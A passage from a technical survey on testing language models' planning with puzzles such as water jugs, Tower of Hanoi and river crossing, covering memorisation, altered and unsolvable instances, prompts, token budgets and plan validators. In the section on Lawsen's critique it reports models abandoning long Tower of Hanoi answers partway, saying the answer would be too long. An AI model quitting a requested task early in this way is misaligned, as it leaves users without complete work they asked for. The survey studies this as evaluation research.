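One defence is to generate new instances. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, did this for 44 kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi. They drew each instance from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities, so an exact match with the training data is very unlikely. Two-jug puzzles with small numbers lack this protection, because a training set could easily include all 1,120 instances with jugs of up to 15 litres. Larger jugs make an exact match less likely, but a model can still use a general recipe it has learned. Srivastava and colleagues regard such learning as legitimate but want to exclude memorised answers. That is reasonable for testing whether a model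 can solve jug puzzles, but new numbers are not enough to test whether it can plan in an unfamiliar situation. The model in *Beyond Forgetting*, for example, had trained directly on jug puzzles.

Another approach is to change a famous puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles by hand, often making the puzzle trivial. In an altered jug puzzle, one jug already holds the required 4 litres, so no pouring is needed, but one model answered that it would take one pour.

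The researchers report nearly perfect scores on the original puzzles. On the altered puzzles, as judged by three people, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Many of the wrong answers repeated the solution to the original puzzle, an error the researchers call "phantom recall". Prompting five small open models not to use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions raised their scores by 5 to 10 percentage points.

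Some of these errors are excusable. In one altered puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the solver must find the probability that two of them collide. The expected answer is zero, because all the ants walk the same way. Three models assumed that the ants pick a direction at random, as in the original puzzle, and answered 3/4. A person might well have taken the strange wording for a mistake and given the same answer. An altered instance should therefore state its changed condition clearly, ideally more than once.

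It is unclear whether a long chain of thought helps. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, but these are different models. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made a cleaner comparison by running some models with their thinking mode on and off. On 80 altered puzzles, with 16 runs each, Qwen3-32B scored 67.7% without thinking and 37.2% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3% and 52.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. Another language model judged that the early part of Qwen3-32B's chain reflected the puzzle's actual conditions in 96% of runs with thinking on. In most of its failures, then, the model seems to have taken the changed condition into account at first and later dropped it. In one example, the puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem,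 and the model treated this as a typing error.

Newer models still had this weakness in 2026, at least with thinking switched off. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) paired 30 riddles with near-copies that have a plain, literal answer. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the copies. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the copies. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the copy. This is good evidence that memory caused some of the errors. But riddles are not planning puzzles, and the models were asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so the study provides little evidence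 about planning with a long chain of thought.

International Policy Digest's *The ‘Artificial Stubbornness’ of ChatGPT when Solving a Simple Puzzle* gives anecdotal evidence from one planning puzzle. A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and the article gave him a boat 100 feet long. ChatGPT's solution, from an unspecified version, still took them across one at a time.

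### Luchins's water jugs

People make a similar mistake. Abraham Luchins reported it in 1942, from experiments in which people had to measure amounts of water with three jugs. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives one of his problems, in which jugs A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves several more problems in a row.

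The solver then gets a problem with a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But it takes five actions, while filling the 23-unit jug and pouring from it into the 3-unit jug takes only two. In Binz and Schulz's (2021) summary of the findings, people kept using the method from earlier trials even when a more efficient one was available. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) report that more practice makes the effect worse.

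The comparison with language models is only an analogy, because Luchins's participants learned the recipe during the experiment, whereas a model may have learned one in training, months before the test. Still, his design shows why the experimenter needs the shortest length from breadth-first search as well as a validator, which would accept the five-action plan even though a shorter one exists. It also shows why each instance should go into a new conversation, as Fascendini and colleagues did with their riddles. Otherwise, earlier puzzles may influence how the model approaches later ones. An experimenter can study that influence by putting several recipe problems before a problem with a shortcut and comparing the result with the shortcut problem alone.

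### Renaming the puzzle

An *obfuscated instance* keeps a puzzle's structure but replaces its meaningful names. In Blocksworld, "pick up block a" might become "zorp q7", and the facts that the hand is empty and the block is clear would also get meaningless names. The preconditions, effects and state space stay the same, so a planner searches exactly as before. If a model does worse on the renamed version, the names must have been helping it.

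PlanBench, the 2022 benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues, made this comparison a standard test by including both ordinary Blocksworld and a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a variant with random names. o1 correctly identified 27% of the unsolvable instances with ordinary names and 16% of those with random names. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and Corrêa and colleagues have since tested frontier models on obfuscated tasks.

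Accuracy can drop after renaming even if the model had not memorised the answers, because familiar names carry information about the rules. A reader knows that an empty jug has nothing to pour, but has to look up what "zorp" does each time. People would probably find the renamed puzzle harder too. Random strings also use more tokens than common words, which matters when the model has a limited token budget.

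A jug puzzle is easy to rename. The jugs become two counters, p and q, with maximum values of 5 and 14. Filling and emptying become operations that set a counter to its maximum or to zero, and pouring becomes an operation that moves as much as possible from one counter to the other. The prompt must state these rules because the model can no longer infer them from the story. The ordinary version should state them too, so that the two prompts differ only in their names.

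### Instances with no solution

Real planning problems sometimes have no solution, and knowing this can be important. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* gives the example of a security analyst who wants to establish that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. Impossible instances also help identify models that produce a plausible plan whatever the question. On the renamed Blocksworld instances with no solution, o1 returned a full but invalid plan 79% of the time and an empty plan 5% of the time. It also sometimes called a solvable instance impossible.

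Those results are from 2024, and several later benchmarks can't be used to update them because they include only solvable puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues' program skips any instance without a solution, Yuan and colleagues list a solution length for all 100 of their jug puzzles, and every rail puzzle comes with a working layout. Unsolvable instances can also get into a test by accident, as some did in Shojaee and colleagues' river-crossing puzzles. A correct answer of "no plan exists" may then be marked as a failure.

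The simplest impossible jug instances are close copies of solvable ones, such as the famous puzzle with a 6-litre jug in place of the 5-litre one. A model that recalls the famous plan will probably offer it for both. However, a model can also recognise that the altered puzzle is impossible from the divisibility test alone, without considering any moves. The instances should therefore include some for which the divisibility test gives the wrong answer. From the previous section, the 8-5-5 puzzle passes the test but is impossible, and the puzzle that starts with 9 litres in a 12-litre jug fails it but is possible.

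For scoring, the experimenter needs two rates:

- the *recognition rate* R, the share of impossible instances for which the model says that no plan exists
- the *false-alarm rate* F, the share of solvable instances for which it says the same

Overall accuracy may not show whether a model can tell impossible instances from solvable ones. Let R be the percentage of impossible instances for which the model answers "no plan exists", and F the percentage of solvable instances for which it gives that answer. If a quarter of the instances are impossible, a model that always answers "no plan exists" has 25% accuracy, but R and F are both 100%, so R − F is zero. R − F is also zero on average for a model that gives this answer at random, however often it does so. A model that is always right has R − F = 100%.

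An answer cut off by the token limit should count as neither a plan nor a claim of impossibility. The prompt should also ask the model to use different wording for an empty plan and for "no plan exists", because an empty plan is correct when a jug already holds the target amount but wrong when the instance is impossible.

A model can guess "no plan exists", so the experimenter can also ask for a proof that a program can check, such as a list of all reachable states like the seven-state table that proved the 8-5-5 puzzle impossible. The answer and the proof should be scored separately, so that a correct answer still gets credit when the list is faulty.

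### A small water-jug test

A test with 40 instances is enough to cover all of this. The experimenter can generate candidates at random, label them by breadth-first search and select from each group:

| Group | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two jugs, with shortest plans of 4 to 16 actions | 12 | 5 and 14 litres, target 3 (12 actions) |
| Three jugs and a tap | 6 | 3, 7 and 11 litres, target 2 (6 actions) |
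| Renamed copies of instances from the first group | 6 | counters with maximum values of 5 and 14, target 3 |
| Solvable puzzles on which a familiar method misleads | 6 | 3 and 5 litres, with 4 litres already in the larger jug |
| Impossible by the divisibility test | 5 | 3 and 6 litres, target 4 |
| Impossible although the divisibility test allows them | 5 | 8, 5 and 5 units, no tap, target 4 |

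The fourth group should also include a problem with a shortcut, like Luchins's, and a solvable instance that fails the divisibility test. The renamed copies should span the same range of plan lengths as the first group, and the experimenter should compare each copy only with its original.

With so few instances, the results for each group are rough. If a model recognises 7 of the 10 impossible instances, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A test this small can reveal a model that invents plans for nearly every impossible instance, but it can't rank two models that recognise 6 and 8 of the 10. Ranking them requires more instances, which a generator can produce with little effort.

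## Putting the puzzle to the model: prompt, token budget and tools

An instance such as jugs of 5 and 14 litres with a target of 3 is ready for a search program but not yet for a language model. The evaluator still has to write out the rules, decide what form the answer should take, limit its length and choose whether the model may run code. Each of these choices affects what the score measures. Here is one way to put that instance:

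```
You have a tap and two unmarked jugs, which hold 5 and 14 litres.
Both jugs start empty.
Legal actions:
  FILL5, FILL14       fill that jug to the brim
  EMPTY5, EMPTY14     pour all its water away
  POUR5-14, POUR14-5  pour from the first jug into the second until
                      the first is empty or the second is full
Goal: exactly 3 litres in either jug.
Any plan that reaches the goal counts, even if a shorter one exists.
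Do not write or run code.
End with one line that starts with PLAN: and lists the actions in order.
If a jug already holds the target amount, write PLAN: NOTHING TO DO.
If no sequence of actions reaches the goal, write NO PLAN EXISTS.
```

The prompt states every rule because the search program also receives them all. Without the lines about filling and pouring, the test would partly measure recall of the usual rules for jug puzzles.

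The fixed last line lets a program read the plan. If the model answers in prose, a person or another model has to translate it into actions, and may repair a faulty plan in the process. With a fixed format, a correct plan fails if it is formatted wrongly, so the evaluator should count format errors separately. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, discard badly formatted answers and sample again, reasoning that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other mistakes too. Resampling suits a system that has to finish a job, but in a test it would give the model extra attempts.

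In a fuller format, the model also writes the state after each action. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used this format in its puzzle tests to distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model wrote down wrongly. Writing the state may also help the model, because the current state is then in its context when it chooses the next move. To test whether a model can keep track of the jugs unprompted, an evaluator should ask for the actions alone.

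### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute over such choices began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (revised that November). The paper used the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld and two less familiar puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one gap between them, and must swap ends by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

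"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alongside its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for final accuracy. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The prompt gave the rules and a small worked example, and asked for the whole plan as a list of moves. A simulator then executed the list.

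| Puzzle | Size | Shortest plan | Where reasoning models' accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | n pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | n blocks | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

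On the easiest instances, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. That size varied between models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, still solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of attempts but never solved it with nine disks.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones near the size at which they began to fail, even though most of the token budget was unused. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even when the researchers put a solution algorithm into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models collapsed at about the same sizes. They took this as evidence that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as devising them.

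The second result is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the standard recursive procedure, which produces the plan directly, while the Checker Jumping prompt contained a backtracking search that tries every move and retreats from dead ends. A model that followed this search would still have had to write it out, which might have taken more text than looking for a pattern by itself.

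Models also did not always apply the rules they were given. The River Crossing prompt included a correct five-move plan for two pairs as its worked example. In a transcript the researchers published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to solve this same two-pair puzzle. It rejected several legal moves as violations, overlooked a real violation in its third move, and returned an invalid plan.

### Whether the answer fits

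Critics responded within days. An Alignment Forum post, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, warned that people who interpret such tests tend to pass over mundane explanations in favour of the exciting hypothesis they set out to test. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment drafted mostly by the language model Claude Opus, proposed that the Tower of Hanoi results arose simply because the answers were too long.

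If a model spends c tokens on each move, a full answer for n disks takes about

T(n) = c × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens, in addition to the chain of thought. Lawsen measured c ≈ 10 for Apple's bracketed format, in which a move looks like [1, 0, 2]. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, asked for sentences such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C" and estimated about 13 tokens per move for most models and about 25 for Claude, which divides text into smaller pieces.

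| Disks | Moves | At 10 tokens per move | At 13 | At 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 3,315 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13,299 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 53,235 | 102,375 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 106,483 | 204,775 |

The wording of a move can therefore determine whether the full answer fits within the token limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a 12-disk answer fits at 10 tokens per move but is far too long at 25. Small jug puzzles don't have this problem, because a 14-action plan takes perhaps 200 tokens, leaving nearly all of the budget for the chain of thought.

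The table also shows that the token limit alone can't explain the collapse at eight disks. The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models repeat the full list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the budget at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that they don't, and in the second version Lawsen accepts the correction and says that the collapse comes well before models reach the limit. Lawsen argues instead that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use. One model wrote, partway through a Tower of Hanoi answer, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

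Igbinedion and colleagues later measured how often models give up on the stated grounds that the answer would be too long. They gave six models towers of 2 to 12 disks, set each model's output limit as high as its developer allowed, and had other language models look for passages where the solver gave this reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which were both in Apple's study, gave up for this stated reason in 73% and 66% of their failed attempts. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

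This supports Lawsen's account for the two models that matter most to the dispute, but the figures are rough. Measured against human readings, the automatic judges wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean transcripts and missed about a fifth of those they should have flagged, so the lowest shares are unreliable. Some of the refusals were also correct, because at the researchers' own estimate of 25 tokens per move, no Claude model could have fitted a 12-disk answer into its 64,000 tokens.

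They also trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful attempts that contained no such complaints. On seven-disk towers, a size it had not trained on, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% (one success in 30) to 6.7% (two in 30). Most of the attempts in which the model no longer complained must have failed for another reason.

Shojaee and colleagues gave a similar answer in their revision. They dropped towers of more than 12 disks and pointed out that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before they could have run out of space. This happened at around move 40 of 255 on eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 on ten. Such an error is a different kind of failure from stopping early to save space, which leaves a correct but unfinished list. An evaluator can distinguish the two only by recording why the output ended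 and where the plan first broke a rule.

Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt specified "the minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest Blocks World plan is much harder than finding a reasonably short one, so a model that followed the instruction may have put effort into a requirement that didn't affect its score. The prompt printed in the revised study no longer contains the word "minimum".

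### River crossings that no one can make

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing instances had no solution. Apple's boat held two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger groups. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) state that with a boat for k people, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross when k is 2 or 3, and any number can cross when k is 4 or more. Six pairs therefore cannot cross with a boat for three, but Apple had tested such instances and marked every answer wrong.

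An exhaustive search would have caught the error. Twelve people and a boat can be arranged across two banks in at most 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, and a program can check them all in well under a second.

In the revised study, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They replied that their conclusion stood because most models had already failed at three pairs, where a valid plan exists and takes only 11 moves. That reply is fair for the models they tested, because accuracy was already close to zero before the puzzle reached the impossible sizes.

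Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had repeated the test in September 2025, two months before that revision. They used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave it only solvable instances, with ten attempts at each setting. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the earlier models had failed. It had the most difficulty, and used the most tokens, with a boat for three and four or especially five pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved instances with up to 100 pairs, which took as many as 200 moves.

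The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent, so this never breaks a rule. A model that finds the routine has no more planning to do, as with the Tower of Hanoi's recursive rule, although it must still write the names in the right order. No such routine exists for five pairs and a boat for three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed on that puzzle even though the plan is much shorter.

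### One move at a time

An evaluator can avoid long answers by asking for a few moves at a time and giving the updated position with each request. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with a fixed number of moves per request for towers of three to ten disks, again using Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten attempts per size. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of earlier moves, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They seldom broke a rule, but often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

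In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a live simulation of the puzzle. The model could move a disk or end the game. The simulation blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one, so the model never had to work out the position itself. Both models collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole plan at once. At eight disks, about 40% of the time that they returned to an earlier position, they repeated a sequence of moves they had already made from it.

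These two studies count against the idea that output length was the main obstacle, but neither is strong evidence about reasoning models in general. The first tested a single model. In the second, only models without a thinking mode had access to the simulation, and each ran once per puzzle size.

Other researchers got much better results by giving the model less to read. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for every move and supplied only the information needed for that move. They also took repeated samples and accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of every alternative. If each sample is right with probability p, and the wrong samples all agree on one alternative, which is the worst case, the chance that the right move wins is

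1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, a wrong move wins about once in a million decisions. A 20-disk tower takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of getting all of them right is about 34%. With k = 4, that chance rises to about 99%. The system, which used relatively small models without a reasoning mode, completed more than a million moves without an error.

Pushkin and Abbé compared the methods on the same models. They put a solution strategy into the prompt and then asked for the whole plan, for any number of moves before a restart, or for one move per call with no history. One move per call generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger instances. Because all three versions used the same strategy, the improvement must have come from how they divided the task. For Checker Jumping, their strategy was a rule for picking a safe move from the current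 board, whereas Apple's was a search procedure.

Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate on any single move stayed at 8% or less up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping it was close to zero for most moves but above 50% for a few, and on those moves more votes make the wrong move more likely to win. Many of these errors came from the notation. The board was written as a row of letters, and the model would leave one R out of a long run of Rs. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers but did not test it.

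Their own method asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, and the move is chosen by a vote among these predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs, using about 43 million tokens per solution.

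| Study | What each call asked for | What the model saw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | the next few moves | the current position | Tower of Hanoi fails from about 8 disks |
| Su and colleagues | one move | the position and all earlier moves | Tower of Hanoi fails earlier than with whole plans |
| Meyerson and colleagues | one move, with voting | only what that move required | 20-disk tower solved without an error |
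| Pushkin and Abbé | one move, with voting and lookahead | the current position and a strategy | 195 to 323 moves of Checker Jumping in most runs |

The systems in the last two rows succeed at something narrower than planning. An outside program keeps the state, passes it on and combines the votes. In Pushkin and Abbé's test, the prompt also contains the strategy, so the model only has to apply a known rule to one position. Such a test shows how reliably a model executes a step. To test whether the model can plan, the evaluator has to leave the strategy out of the prompt. If the model is being compared with a search program that returns a complete plan, it should return one too.

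### What is left of Apple's findings

Several studies have reproduced the sharp fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi for models of that generation. Su and colleagues found it with whole plans, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues with short requests, and Igbinedion and colleagues with six models, none of which solved more than about a fifth of the ten-disk towers. The fall also occurs without the familiar labels. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) numbered ten disks in random order, asked only for the first c moves, and found the same decline as c increased. Random sampling doesn't explain the fall, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse when Shojaee and colleagues had it take the most probable token every time, and its accuracy reached zero at eight disks.

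Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found the decline in reasoning effort when they counted tokens, but they warn that the total can mislead. In a stepwise test, a mistake ends the attempt, so a model that fails early has a low total however hard it worked on each request. The average per request is the better measure, and it also fell once the towers became too large. Lawsen suggested that a model may write less because it expects the answer not to fit, which would produce the same decline.

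The River Crossing results for six or more pairs are no longer valid. The models did fail at three pairs, but that failure seems specific to them, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with the two-person boat a few months later. The finding that including an algorithm in the prompt doesn't help still holds for whole plans. Pushkin and Abbé put a strategy into every prompt, so their results don't show whether it also holds for single moves.

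Apple tested models from late 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so the puzzle sizes at which they collapsed are a poor guide to what a current model can do. In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested models on puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model collapsed except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On water jugs, all the models were perfect up to the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth, and none passed the fifth. Even Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model. Apple's study remains useful for its design, which has adjustable puzzle sizes and a simulator, and for the list of mistakes that critics found in it.

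### Token budget and reasoning effort

The studies in this dispute used different token budgets. Su and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens for a whole plan, Apple 64,000, and Igbinedion and colleagues up to 128,000 for o4-mini. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting that makes the chain of thought longer or shorter. Pushkin and Abbé ran o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on low effort, so the puzzle sizes at which their simpler methods failed are not those models' limits.

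A small token budget tests whether a model can solve the puzzle with little reasoning, while a large one comes closer to testing whether it can solve the puzzle at all. Both are worth testing, and users make the same choice when they set a time limit for a search program. For the jug test, it makes sense to run every instance at the highest effort and largest output limit available, then repeat the test at a lower setting. If accuracy barely changes, the budget was not limiting it.

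Most model APIs report whether the model ended its answer or reached the token limit. Evaluators should record this and the token count with each answer. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a plan is unfinished because the model reached the limit or because it stopped before then.

### Code and other tools

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the models wrote their programs in under 5,000 tokens, with "very high accuracy" over a small, unspecified number of trials. Lawsen concluded that the models' reasoning was intact and that they had failed only at writing out all the moves.

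That overstates the result a little, because the recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that the models had almost certainly seen many times. The result shows that they knew the method and could express it, but not that they could have worked it out for an unfamiliar puzzle or carried out the steps without running code.

Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where a teacher who already knows the answer asks students to integrate by hand to see whether they understand the method. The comparison holds if the aim is to study chains of thought. If someone only needs the puzzle solved, banning tools makes no sense, and accuracy with tools is the figure that matters.

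"With tools" can mean several things. Su and colleagues' simulation enforced the rules and kept track of the disks but did no searching. A tool that runs code lets the model write a breadth-first search, and a planner does all the searching itself. The evaluator should name the tool and keep each tool's results separate. To test a model without tools, the evaluator should switch them off in the settings as well as forbid code in the prompt, since some chat products run code without being asked.

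### Worked examples and instructions on how to think

The prompt can also tell the model how to solve the puzzle. In 2024 this was usually done with worked examples. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this approach on Blocksworld with two leading models of the time, using examples that varied in generality. The examples helped substantially only when they closely matched the type of problem being asked, and the benefit faded as the stacks of blocks grew taller than those in the examples. The models had learned a pattern for particular cases rather than the general procedure the examples were meant to teach. Those models are now outdated, but the test design is still useful. An evaluator who puts a six-action jug plan in the prompt should also test on plans of 12 and 14 actions.

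A more recent experiment used instructions instead of examples, on a puzzle similar to the jug puzzle. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) introduces LiquidWorld, a set of 189 problems in which the solver mixes liquids to a recipe. In one of them, three vessels each hold 10 litres of a different liquid, and a fourth must end up with 5 litres that are 40% of the first, 40% of the second and 20% of the third. The solution is to pour in 2, 2 and 1 litres. Harder problems start with liquids that are already mixed, or require the solver to pour liquids through an intermediate vessel.

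The solver can pour any amount in this puzzle, unlike in a jug puzzle. There are infinitely many possible actions, so breadth-first search can't list them, and the solver has to calculate the amounts from equations. The validator allows an error of 0.05 litres.

Li and Kingsford's prompt is based on means-ends analysis, a method Newell and Simon described in the early days of artificial intelligence. The model compares the current state with the goal, picks one difference, and proposes an action that would reduce it. If the action lacks something, such as the amount to pour, the model must find it as a subgoal before committing to the action. It then writes out the contents of every vessel and repeats the process.

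The comparison also included ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a prompt that makes the model write out a search with backtracking. Seven models attempted each problem three times with each prompt.

| Model | Chain of thought | Written search | Means-ends analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | 71.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
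| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% |

On the problems with intermediate vessels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 33.3% to 87.4%. The model could evidently do the calculations, but it usually didn't do all of them with the ordinary prompt.

Part of the gain might come from longer output, since the means-ends prompt typically led to 1.8 to 3.8 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. To check this, Li and Kingsford scored the ordinary prompt on its best attempt out of three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reached 86.8%, still below the 94.5% it averaged on single attempts with the means-ends prompt. Four of the seven models, including Sonnet, still did better with the means-ends prompt, but GPT-5.4 and the two smallest models did not.

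When they removed the instruction to write out every state, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell only to 90.5%, and when they removed the subgoals instead, it fell to 91.0%. Either half of the prompt was enough for most of the improvement. They had switched off the thinking mode in all seven models so that it would not interfere with the prompts. A reasoning model may already write out states and subgoals without being told to, and would then gain less. This is easy to check in a jug test by running the same 40 instances twice, once with the plain prompt and once with an added line that asks for the contents of both jugs after every action.

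## Checking the plan and finding the first wrong step

A program can check a plan by carrying it out. For jugs of 5 and 14 litres and a target of 3, it performs the model's actions in order, 12 of them if the plan is a shortest one, and checks the last state. For puzzles with several solutions, Srivastava and colleagues list every solution in advance and accept any of them. This works for Sudoku but not for jug puzzles, which have infinitely many valid plans because a solver can fill and empty a jug any number of times along the way.

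### A validator for two jugs

The validator below takes jug capacities a and b, a target g and a list of actions. It closely follows the one in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which tested models on nine kinds of puzzle. Unlike that validator, this one also reports what went wrong.

```
x, y = 0, 0
for each action in the plan, numbered i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
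    if action is "fill small":             x = a
    else if action is "fill large":        y = b
    else if action is "empty small":       x = 0
    else if action is "empty large":       y = 0
    else if action is "small into large":  d = min(x, b - y); x = x - d; y = y + d
    else if action is "large into small":  d = min(y, a - x); x = x + d; y = y - d
    else: return "illegal action at step i"
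if x = g or y = g: return "valid"
return "goal not reached: the plan ends at (x, y)"
```

The nine-puzzle study itself supplies a good faulty plan: the solution for jugs of 3 and 5, mentioned earlier, that stops one pour short of 4 litres. Its states correspond to the first five actions in this table:

| Step | Action | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fill large | (0, 5) |
| 2 | large into small | (3, 2) |
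| 3 | empty small | (0, 2) |
| 4 | large into small | (2, 0) |
| 5 | fill large | (2, 5) |
| 6 | large into small | (3, 4) |

Given the first five actions, the validator returns "goal not reached: the plan ends at (2, 5)". Given all six, it returns "valid". The study's own validator would also have rejected the study's example. The study's example for Checker Jumping also stops before reaching the goal. With one checker of each colour, it shows two moves, which leave the red checker in the middle of the board, although the study's formula gives a minimum of three.

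The validator tests the goal only after the last action, so it rejects a plan that measures 4 litres and then pours them away. An evaluator who wants to accept such plans should move the test inside the loop and say so in the prompt. The validator also accepts actions that change nothing, such as emptying an empty jug.

A validator can have bugs. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the other colour, but the nine-puzzle study's pseudocode checks only that the jumped square is occupied. A validator is worth testing on plans from breadth-first search, to see whether it rejects valid plans, and on deliberately broken copies of them, to see whether it accepts invalid ones.

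### VAL and judge models

A program called VAL can check plans for any puzzle written in PDDL, so researchers don't need a new validator for each one. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, trace it to the third International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The organisers had precisely defined the meaning of descriptions in the competition's language, PDDL2.1, which gave entrants a shared definition of a valid plan that a program could apply. According to ICAPS's *Resources*, a page in the competition's archive, VAL also checks syntax and types. A type error would be an action that stacks a block on something that isn't a block.

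A PDDL validator keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. For each action, it checks that the preconditions are on the list, then removes and adds facts according to the action's effects. Suppose block a stands on block b and the goal is to have b on a. A correct plan unstacks a, puts it down, picks up b and stacks b on a. If the model leaves out the put-down step, the validator stops at "pick up b", because that action requires an empty hand and the hand still holds a.

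An error in the PDDL description can make VAL's verdict wrong. If the description omitted the precondition that the hand be empty, VAL would accept a step that picks up b while the hand still holds a. VAL has also had bugs, and other programmers have written independent validators to complement it.

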